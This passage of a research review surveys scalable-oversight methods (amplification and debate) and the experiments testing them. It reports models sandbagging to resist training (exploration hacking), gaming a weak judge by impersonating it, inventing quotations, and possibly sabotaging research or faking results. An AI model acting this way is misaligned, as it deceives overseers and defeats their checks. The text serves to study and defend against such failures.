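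Christiano's favourite example at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose training produced a series of ever stronger players, each of which learned from the one before. This is good evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can increase ability. It is much weaker evidence about alignment, because the rules of Go decide who has won, and no move, however strange, can change those rules or persuade a judge to misread the board. One participant in the prize discussion suggested changing the set-up so that the program could influence the judge, then checking whether training became unstable. That experiment would have been a closer test of whether alignment survives repetition, which was the point in dispute.

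### Why Christiano looked for another algorithm

Christiano eventually changed his mind because of the problem of how a team can learn from a large amount of data. He remembered first discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016. At the time, he thought the learning might take place inside the tree of helpers, with each helper studying some of the data and passing on what it found. The main open question would then have been how to keep that process aligned.

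He came to doubt that the tree could do the learning. Suppose the data consists of a billion sentences in a foreign language. One group of helpers studies the first half, another the second, and each passes on a summary of the patterns it found. The team may need those summaries to justify the translation of a single phrase, but they may be too large for the distilled assistant to memorise and may take too much computation to recompute for every question. Gradient descent can fit a network to all the data without producing any summary that a helper could check.

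So Christiano began to think that amplification could provide, at best, an "enlightened prior", a well-considered set of starting beliefs that some other process would have to update on the evidence. By early 2018 he thought the approach needed more fundamental additions. His views might have changed sooner, but he had moved to more applied work in 2016 and had taken a long time to work out what an algorithm must do to be safe in the worst case.

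*My research methodology* explains why the missing knowledge is a safety problem as well as a practical one. An AI that learns from videos might learn to predict things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a distant computer. Those predictions could be worth a lot of money, so a developer who refused to use them would fall behind competitors. But a developer who used them would be relying on knowledge that the amplified team could not reach, and might approve a plan in which the distant computer hacks the cameras.

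Christiano also thought that very large trees of helpers would probably fail even if an assistant could memorise them. He based this on Beth Barnes's report on obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side in a debate can locate. Similarly, in amplification, H might divide a question in a way that looks sensible but includes a part that no assistant knows how to answer. If the assistants guess, the final answer may be wrong. H can't always distinguish this from a good division without checking the entire tree, which distillation was supposed to make unnecessary.

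Christiano did not present any of this as a proof. In 2021 he wrote, "I don't think it's super obvious that this approach can't work", and added that nobody had yet written up very clean arguments against it. In a separate discussion of knowledge that people can't access, he said it was not very plausible that either amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own. But he denied that he had become more pessimistic about amplification, and said he was trying to identify its hardest cases.

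### Could anyone have repaired it?

Greenblatt thinks amplification "with some improvements" could not plausibly have become a scalable solution, especially a competitive one. Two readers asked him for his reasons. The best available argument for this view is Christiano's own account of the learning problem, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

That account gives good reason to think amplification fails if people and assistants can only use a network's knowledge by reproducing it in small steps. The argument assumes limited computing power, since a developer with unlimited computing power could work out the missing summaries again for every question. It also doesn't rule out adding another way to reach the knowledge. Imitative generalisation was an attempt to add one while keeping the assistants. Whether it counts as a repair of amplification or a replacement for it, it has not produced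 a method that works in the worst case.

Yudkowsky's forecast that amplification would not become a complete solution has held up so far, but some of his reasons have held up better than others. His doubts about short-lived helpers resemble the problem that later persuaded Christiano, since both are about understanding that isn't contained in any small part of the team. His argument about exact imitation mattered less, because Christiano already agreed that he could not rely on exact imitation. Nobody has shown that informed oversight is impossible, which was one of the results that Christiano said would largely convince him.

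Researchers also stopped discussing parts of the scheme without settling whether they worked. One reader who searched the forum where Christiano had published his proposals found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years, and asked whether the problem had become unimportant or too hard. Lack of interest is weak evidence of a fatal flaw, since researchers also abandon promising ideas when they change jobs or find something easier to test.

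The inductive part of iterated amplification has held up better than the rest. Some researchers now propose using each generation of language models to supervise a slightly smarter one, without requiring anyone to divide the work into tiny pieces or copy a person exactly. One defender of this approach argues that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus shows the first step works, because it is fairly smart and well aligned. He also argues that a new model is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can give it good values early and try to preserve them. He cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AIs that had some, successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model.

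Anthropic's test with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 provides similar evidence, but it too covers only one step between models of nearly equal ability, so it can't show how errors accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of losing alignment at each step would be almost impossible to detect in one such experiment, yet over 50 generations it would add up to a chance of about 40 per cent. Developers who rely on this method will need a way to find and correct errors that the previous supervisor missed.

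## Debate: can a judge see through an argument too large to check?

Debate relies on an opponent to find mistakes, rather than on a team of helpers as iterated amplification does. Each AI is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes, so a judge who could never find a mistake alone may only have to confirm one that one of the AIs has pointed out.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a simple form of debate between two AIs. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The AIs learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other many times. After training, an AI can give its opening answer without a debate.

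Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather in August. A complete comparison would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it, as a game of Go does through the tree of possible games. If two strong players choose the path, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

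Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### What a perfect debate could decide

They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In the analogy, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems it can decide depend on the help it gets:

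- Without help, the judge can decide the problems in the class P, which it can solve by itself.
- If one AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can decide the problems in NP. These may be very hard to solve, but a correct solution is easy to check, as with a large sudoku.
- If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponentially many steps.

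Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a long computation. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice says there are 169, she also has to say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct number, 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half, which has 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only adds and subtracts along the way, then tests whether that number is prime. For numbers up to 100 digits long, about 330 splits would be enough.

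But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and with numbers of 100 digits, no real computer could count the primes to find out. The PSPACE result avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues wanted to show that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict the AIs, but they did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

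Later theoretical work suggests that the judge needs to check even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can decide PSPACE problems with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, even if the judge also gets some fixed advice for each problem size. If the full judging procedure would need a circuit with a million components, about 23 queries are enough. But this result doesn't establish whether a debater with limited computing power could find the right thing to show the judge.

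### Ambiguity, a flaw that new rules could remove

Beth Barnes, Christiano and several collaborators tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found many ways for a dishonest debater to win, and for most of them they found a rule that took the advantage away.

Ambiguity was one of these problems. Suppose a dishonest debater says a bridge can carry heavy traffic. If the debate turns to the weight of lorries, he says he meant a large number of cars. If it turns to the number of cars, he says he meant heavy vehicles. Each reply is reasonable by itself, and the judge sees only one of them.

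The remedy was cross-examination. Because the debaters are software, the organisers can easily save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If a dishonest debater settles every detail in advance, the opponent has a definite error to attack. Otherwise, different copies will give different answers, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

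Cross-examination also extended the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. As before, the debaters needed unlimited computing power.

*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes several other repairs, including one for overconfidence. If the honest debater says something is 98 per cent likely and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent, the dishonest answer looks better in 98 cases out of 100. A logarithmic score corrects this. The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so exaggerating loses points overall.

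These flaws were solvable subproblems. In each case the researchers changed a rule but kept the judge and the goal of getting honest answers to any question that has a step-by-step justification.

### An error that neither debater can find

The same experiments exposed a problem that the researchers could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the error even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

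Suppose an argument depends on every one of its 1,000 steps, and exactly one is wrong. Checking a step takes so much work that neither debater knows which one it is. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error; otherwise, the judge examines a correct step.

A true argument can also have 1,000 steps. The dishonest debater then says that it must contain an error, although she can't say where. If the judge initially thought the two cases were equally likely, checking one step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50 per cent to only 50.025 per cent. Accepting such arguments would reward debaters who lie, but the judge can't reject them all without rejecting true ones too.

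Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, to illustrate the problem. Efficient tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could tell which one for every X, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge might see that a proof about primality tests is much easier to check than a claim about unknown factors.

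The physics questions in their experiments worried them more. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the ones they studied, using a simple method. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats. If her answer is wrong, she soon has many false but plausible assumptions, and she doesn't need to know which ones are false. The honest arguments could be long and fragile too, and the judge often needed at least 99 per cent confidence in a small piece before the honest side could win.

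An honest expert's argument can differ from the thinking behind it, so the expert may not be able to discredit the liar's argument by pointing out that nobody would really reach the conclusion that way. Someone with years of experience may rightly be 90 per cent sure of an answer but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check.

Irving and others had already noticed that perfect play could be too hard to compute. The new evidence was that people could often create such situations in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can essentially trust only what debaters with limited computing power could have proved in full. In the complexity analogy, this reduces debate's reach from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. They had no fix for this. Debate still worked for arguments that were small enough to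 search or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they believed that many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making the argument explicit. Their basic protocol has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, in pieces small enough for a person to judge.
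2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Her transcript records her decision about every study, including whether its methods were sound. Bob predicts what a human expert would say about each decision and reports the first one that Alice got wrong. He may have to go through the whole transcript, but the expert answers only one question.

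"Doubly efficient" means that the protocol saves effort for both the honest AI and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem directly, and it can still beat a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the transcript gets. A more complicated version allows for human judgements that vary by having Alice predict the probability that people will answer yes and letting Bob challenge the prediction.

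This works for problems that an AI can write out in full. But an AI may reach an answer through shortcuts that no person can judge. If it takes 1,000 such steps and each one needs 1,000 simple steps to justify it, the full transcript has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 work, describes a shorter way. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

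The original difficulty returns because Bob may not know which of the 1,000 steps to pick. The post describes an attempted repair: Bob sets Alice a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows. If Alice claims to know that a large number has no factors in any of several intervals, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice to make the same kind of judgment about the product. A wrong answer would show that she can't do what she claims.

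This requires Bob to create realistic problems with hidden answers, which he can't always do. The post's counterexample is a cryptographic puzzle for which making up an instance with a known solution is as hard as solving one. The copy of Alice might also say that it doesn't know. The researchers could not state precisely when her failure on one problem should count against her on another, so they did not get this repair to work.

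### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, stopped asking Bob to find the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
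3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth or falsehood might go together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
5. At the bottom, a human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

In each round, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities imply about it. If the two differ, Alice gains in proportion to the difference when she named the right direction and loses when she named the wrong one. Bob's score is always the negative of hers. The stakes grow each round, so an inconsistency late in the debate outweighs whatever Bob gained earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn at random using Bob's first probability.

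The 1,000-step argument with one error shows why this helps. Suppose Alice divides it into ten groups of 100 steps, then each group into ten groups of ten, and finally into single steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the error is. He gives the main claim a probability of zero, each large group 90 per cent, each small group 99 per cent and each step 99.9 per cent. These numbers are consistent at every level. Alice can't locate the error either. If she says in the last round that 99.9 per cent is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing from Bob's ignorance.

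Under the theorem, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has an argument that meets a stability condition, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). The exponent depends on d, the number of times the argument is divided, and ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. With ρ = 4 and three divisions, the minimum is 1/256. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can limit her average score to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This limit doesn't depend on the stability condition. Developers can therefore use Alice's average score after training to judge whether the training has worked.

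The computation Bob needs for this guarantee grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into very few pieces at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could do this in practice without already knowing the truth, so training would have to find Bob some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that the theory should cover what debaters can learn as well as which strategies would win.

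### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. More precisely, suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting chance of getting the main claim wrong is at most ρ times ε.

An argument that relies on a majority of scientific studies can meet this condition. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies support a drug. At least 15 of those 60 must be wrong before the majority disappears. To deny the conclusion with certainty, Bob must therefore give the 60 studies an average chance of at least 25 per cent of being wrong. This makes his errors easy to expose, and ρ is 4.

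An argument that needs every step to be right does not meet the condition for any small ρ. Suppose all 1,000 steps in the earlier example are correct. A dishonest Bob can still give the same probabilities as before, which are consistent with a false conclusion even though each step is off by only 0.001. An honest Alice scores 0.001, below the 1/256 she would need under the rules for ρ = 4. Changing the rules to allow for a more fragile argument would restore her guarantee, but it would shrink the reward for honesty so much that developers would need about 1,000 debates to see a useful signal.

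The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The new definition limits the error in the overall probability of each subclaim, whereas the original used conditional probabilities.

### Did the new protocol solve the problem?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol mitigates obfuscated arguments. In their view, stability affects how useful debate is but not whether it is safe, because a liar can't gain from a fragile argument, though some true answers also go unrewarded. They think this is reasonable when the evidence consists of fuzzy human judgements, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. They suggest that AIs might prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer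 can check and use debate for everything else, but they leave open whether the important questions can be divided this way.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments very much. She had always seen the problem as one of telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge could already guard against liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original report, and she found the paper's title a little misleading.

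Her objection is correct if the goal is the one from 2020, to learn anything that a model knows and could justify step by step. The 1,000-step argument is still unsolved under that goal. The new protocol achieves a narrower but valuable goal. It lets honest debaters win with robust arguments, even when a dishonest opponent could have built an obfuscated one, and it needs far fewer debates than searching the whole argument would. It doesn't solve the rest of the flaw, but assumes that a robust argument is available.

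*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) makes this boundary much sharper. It gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

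In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least 15 of her 60 supporting studies are wrong, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her. With three such levels of argument, his chance is at least 1/64 per debate. About 190 debates would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching her at least once, although the full argument contains 729,000 pieces. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob can win by pointing this out even if she is telling the truth.

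This version removes two weaknesses of the earlier protocol. Its guarantee holds for each individual question rather than only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other debater does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's winning strategy could depend in a complicated way on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time. For three levels in which all ten subclaims must be true, a checker that is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 900 answers. Some of these can be Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so a person doesn't have to answer 900 questions. But on these assumptions, no protocol can check the 1,000-step argument this reliably with far fewer answers than it has steps.

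### What might still change

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, but a real debater may know more than this assumption allows. It may have learned where errors usually occur, or have concepts that help it quickly find which part of an argument to examine. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters have this ability and accept their long arguments in those cases. The theorem doesn't rule out such a protocol, but nobody has found one that works in general.

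The 2025 protocol also assumes that Bob can draw on the same knowledge and heuristics as Alice. One of the researchers accepted that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob could not defend against. Stability gives little protection against human errors that all go in the same direction. If people consistently underrate claims that sound negative, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this, and Bob loses points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. The researchers regard this as a major open problem.

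Stable arguments may not need a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able AIs, one of which has to be truthful. They designed protocols in which a single untrusted AI proves its answer to a weak checker, provided that the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. If the answer would survive changes to 1 per cent of the judgements, the checker needs to ask for roughly 100 of them, ignoring smaller factors. They also cite an impossibility result for computations that depend on every judgement being right. Debate keeps one advantage, which is that debaters can divide up the problem as they go, while these protocols need a fixed description of the whole computation at the start.

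All three lines of work therefore depend on how often important questions have robust answers. They suggest that asking several people the same question, or finding more independent evidence, could make an argument more robust. This works when the main danger is a careless judge or a bad study, but it works less well for the legal contract that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to motivate their 2023 protocol, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. If 101 people check each of 1,000 clauses and the majority decides, one careless reader can no longer change the result. But one bad clause still makes the whole contract bad, so the result can depend on only 51 of the 101,000 answers. The same problem arises when checking that a large program contains no back door. For such questions, an AI would have to write out the full justification or find a different kind of argument. Nobody has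 yet measured how many of the questions that matter for safety are like this.

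## Debate in practice: will training find the honest strategy, and can people judge it?

Greenblatt's two objections to debate would stand even if every theorem about it were correct. The first is that a model might avoid certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. The second is that people might misjudge the small question left at the end of a debate, however well the debaters have narrowed it down.

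The theorems describe debaters who play their best strategies before a judge who gets that last question right. They don't show that training will find those strategies, just as the existence of a perfect chess strategy doesn't show that a particular training run will find it. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, separates the two issues by imagining a computation in which debaters follow every branch of an argument instead of one, and people judge every end point. He asks whether this computation would give safe answers even with small errors in it, and whether training for debate would reproduce those answers. Systematic human bias can make the computation itself go wrong, and exploration hacking can prevent training from reproducing its answers.

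### What a developer would have to show

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would need to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

They imagine an AI, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they examine is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Developers train the AI through debate and continue this training while it works, holding debates about its actions and regularly updating it on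 the verdicts.

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the AI is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit while the AI is in use.
4. An AI with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

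All four have to be true. A developer who was 80 per cent sure of each, and thought them independent, should be only 41 per cent sure of the whole argument.

The fourth claim allows for errors but assumes that each one is as harmful as possible. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run, an average of 0.1 per cent of them are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is roughly one in ten million. But an AI that behaved perfectly in 99 runs could take 100 bad actions in the next and still have the same average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to make it harder to coordinate bad actions in this way, though they accept that an AI might interfere with the reset, or that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

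Greenblatt's objections are requirements in this argument. The first claim needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. The second needs human judgements with limited systematic error and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate for that protocol.

They list five areas of unsolved problems:

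- Debate protocols need to be more efficient and to work on less stable arguments. They also need to prevent ambiguity, as cross-examination does but prover-estimator debate does not.
- Experiments need to show whether training reaches an equilibrium, whether obfuscated arguments actually appear, and where people make predictable mistakes.
- Nobody knows how serious exploration hacking is or how to rule it out.
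- Some settings are high-stakes, so that a single bad action could be disastrous and retraining afterwards would come too late.
- It is unclear how far honest answers to questions lead to good actions.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. But their sketch makes the dispute easier to follow, because critics can now name the claim they expect to fail.

### Strategies that training never sees

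Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-rewarded behaviours more likely, but it can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. Suppose Bob knows an argument that would expose Alice but uses it in only one debate in a million. There is about a 90 per cent chance that he never uses it in 100,000 training debates. His reward levels off, and the developers may think he has learned to play as well as he can.

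Competition gives some protection, since Bob loses debates by staying silent. But developers often train one network to play both roles. If that network has a reason to hide something from people, it may do so as both Alice and Bob.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missing strategies. Developers could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her, to see whether her reward falls. They could let a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and use the best ones to estimate how much reward is available. They could also look inside the network, perhaps with heuristic explanations of the kind ARC hopes to find. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect to need new methods for looking inside the network. They are optimistic because developers can measure reward, which makes the target fairly well defined, unlike scheming, which has no precise definition.

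But an exploration guarantee is useful only if the judge is reliable. If the judge is biased, a model that explores more thoroughly will find more ways to exploit the bias, so a developer can't solve the two problems separately and assume the combination is safe.

There is now some direct evidence that exploration hacking is possible. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to hold back on selected tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities on those tasks, but still did well on related ones. Monitoring could detect these models, and training them to imitate examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. Some ordinary frontier models also reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training.

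These results don't show that a model would start exploration hacking by itself, and the experiments did not involve debate. The remedy may also be hard to apply where debate matters most, because people can't train a model to imitate superhuman arguments if they can't produce or recognise examples of them.

### Errors that all point the same way

Random mistakes by judges tend to average out over many debates, but debaters learn to exploit systematic ones. Irving's example is automated safety research, which many organisations plan to check using methods like debate. People love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work, so an AI trained on their verdicts could learn to supply schemes that look promising.

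Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for cases where people are wrong about a small share of questions, say at most 1 per cent, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any 1 per cent of the possible questions and rewrite the human answers to them, so Alice can win only if her argument survives the most damaging set of errors he can find. Bob has to commit to his choice beforehand so that he can't rewrite answers opportunistically. The organisers hold him to it with a saved copy, as in cross-examination.

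The guarantee assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and whether it holds depends on which questions the 1 per cent error rate covers. People who get 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions wrong have an error rate of 1 per cent. But skilled debaters might steer every debate towards those 10,000, and people would then be wrong every time. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters produce, but those may look very strange, and somebody still has to find out how often people get them right.

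Another objection, from a commenter, was that all the facts relevant to one question may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could rewrite every one of them and defeat Alice even when she is right. The protocol would then be safe but rarely useful. Asked how to set the permitted error rate, Irving suggested giving some questions to larger expert teams with more time, to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Failing that, developers could raise the permitted rate until debate stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. This would base the safety margin on the error rate at which debate still makes progress rather than on how often people err, and Irving admitted that it "isn't amazing".

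### People judging AI debates

The early experiments mostly let debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped in this setup. When Kenton and others removed this advantage the same year, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, which would tell us little about whether a judge can check difficult reasoning.

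In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The participants had no special difficulty accessing information, but about half began with a false general belief about their topic, and the rest with a true one. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

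Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. With a single AI adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Debate helped people correct themselves, but they were still poor judges, since guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added no benefit.

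Rhetorical tricks can mislead people even when an opponent is there to answer them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Among 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick.

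None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers also told the AIs which trick to use, and kept only debates in which it had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The study therefore shows that people are vulnerable to such tactics, but it doesn't measure how often training would produce them. Liu and colleagues found that speaking order had an even larger effect: 63 per cent of verdicts were correct when the truthful side spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

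### Replacing the person with a weaker AI

People can't judge the enormous number of debates that training requires, so developers would usually train an AI to stand in for them. The AI may fail to predict what people would say. It may also be a worse judge than they are, although neither kind of judge is reliably better. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which AI judges imitating particular kinds of people did better than the human judges, at 78.5 against 70.1 per cent.

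Elasky and colleagues have a more specific explanation for the mixed results. In their experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the judge hear only from the proposer, and had no clear effect in the other two. In one of the three pairs that improved, the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt.

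Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

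Gemini 3 Flash was a much better judge of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a critic's help, even though it solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5 per cent for Pro. However, a proposed answer to such a puzzle is often much easier to check than to find, which may not be true of a research plan.

### What debaters learn when they train

None of these studies used debaters trained to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI's verdicts provide the reward for another. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved difficult mathematics problems, and Bob, the same network with a different prompt, criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward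 was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90 per cent of her answers. With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and Alice did not develop these habits. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and rewarding correct answers. Perhaps more usefully, Alice's accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key would not need to guess when to stop training.

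But Bob did not become honest. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out some real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. The safety case requires both debaters to be honest at equilibrium, so better answers from Alice alone don't show that training has found the honest strategy described in the theorems.

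Bob's criticisms also had to be short. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words worked in this experiment, but they may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. He learned to do this only slowly, although he could learn to identify correct solutions when that was his only task. A debater may therefore know the truth and still be unable to convince a weak judge of it, even when rewarded directly for doing so.

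Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. This is mildly reassuring about exploration hacking. But Alice still gave some right answers for training to reinforce, and an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to overcome than a learned goal. The researchers call the experiment a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour for later work.

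### Repair debate, or limit how far to trust it?

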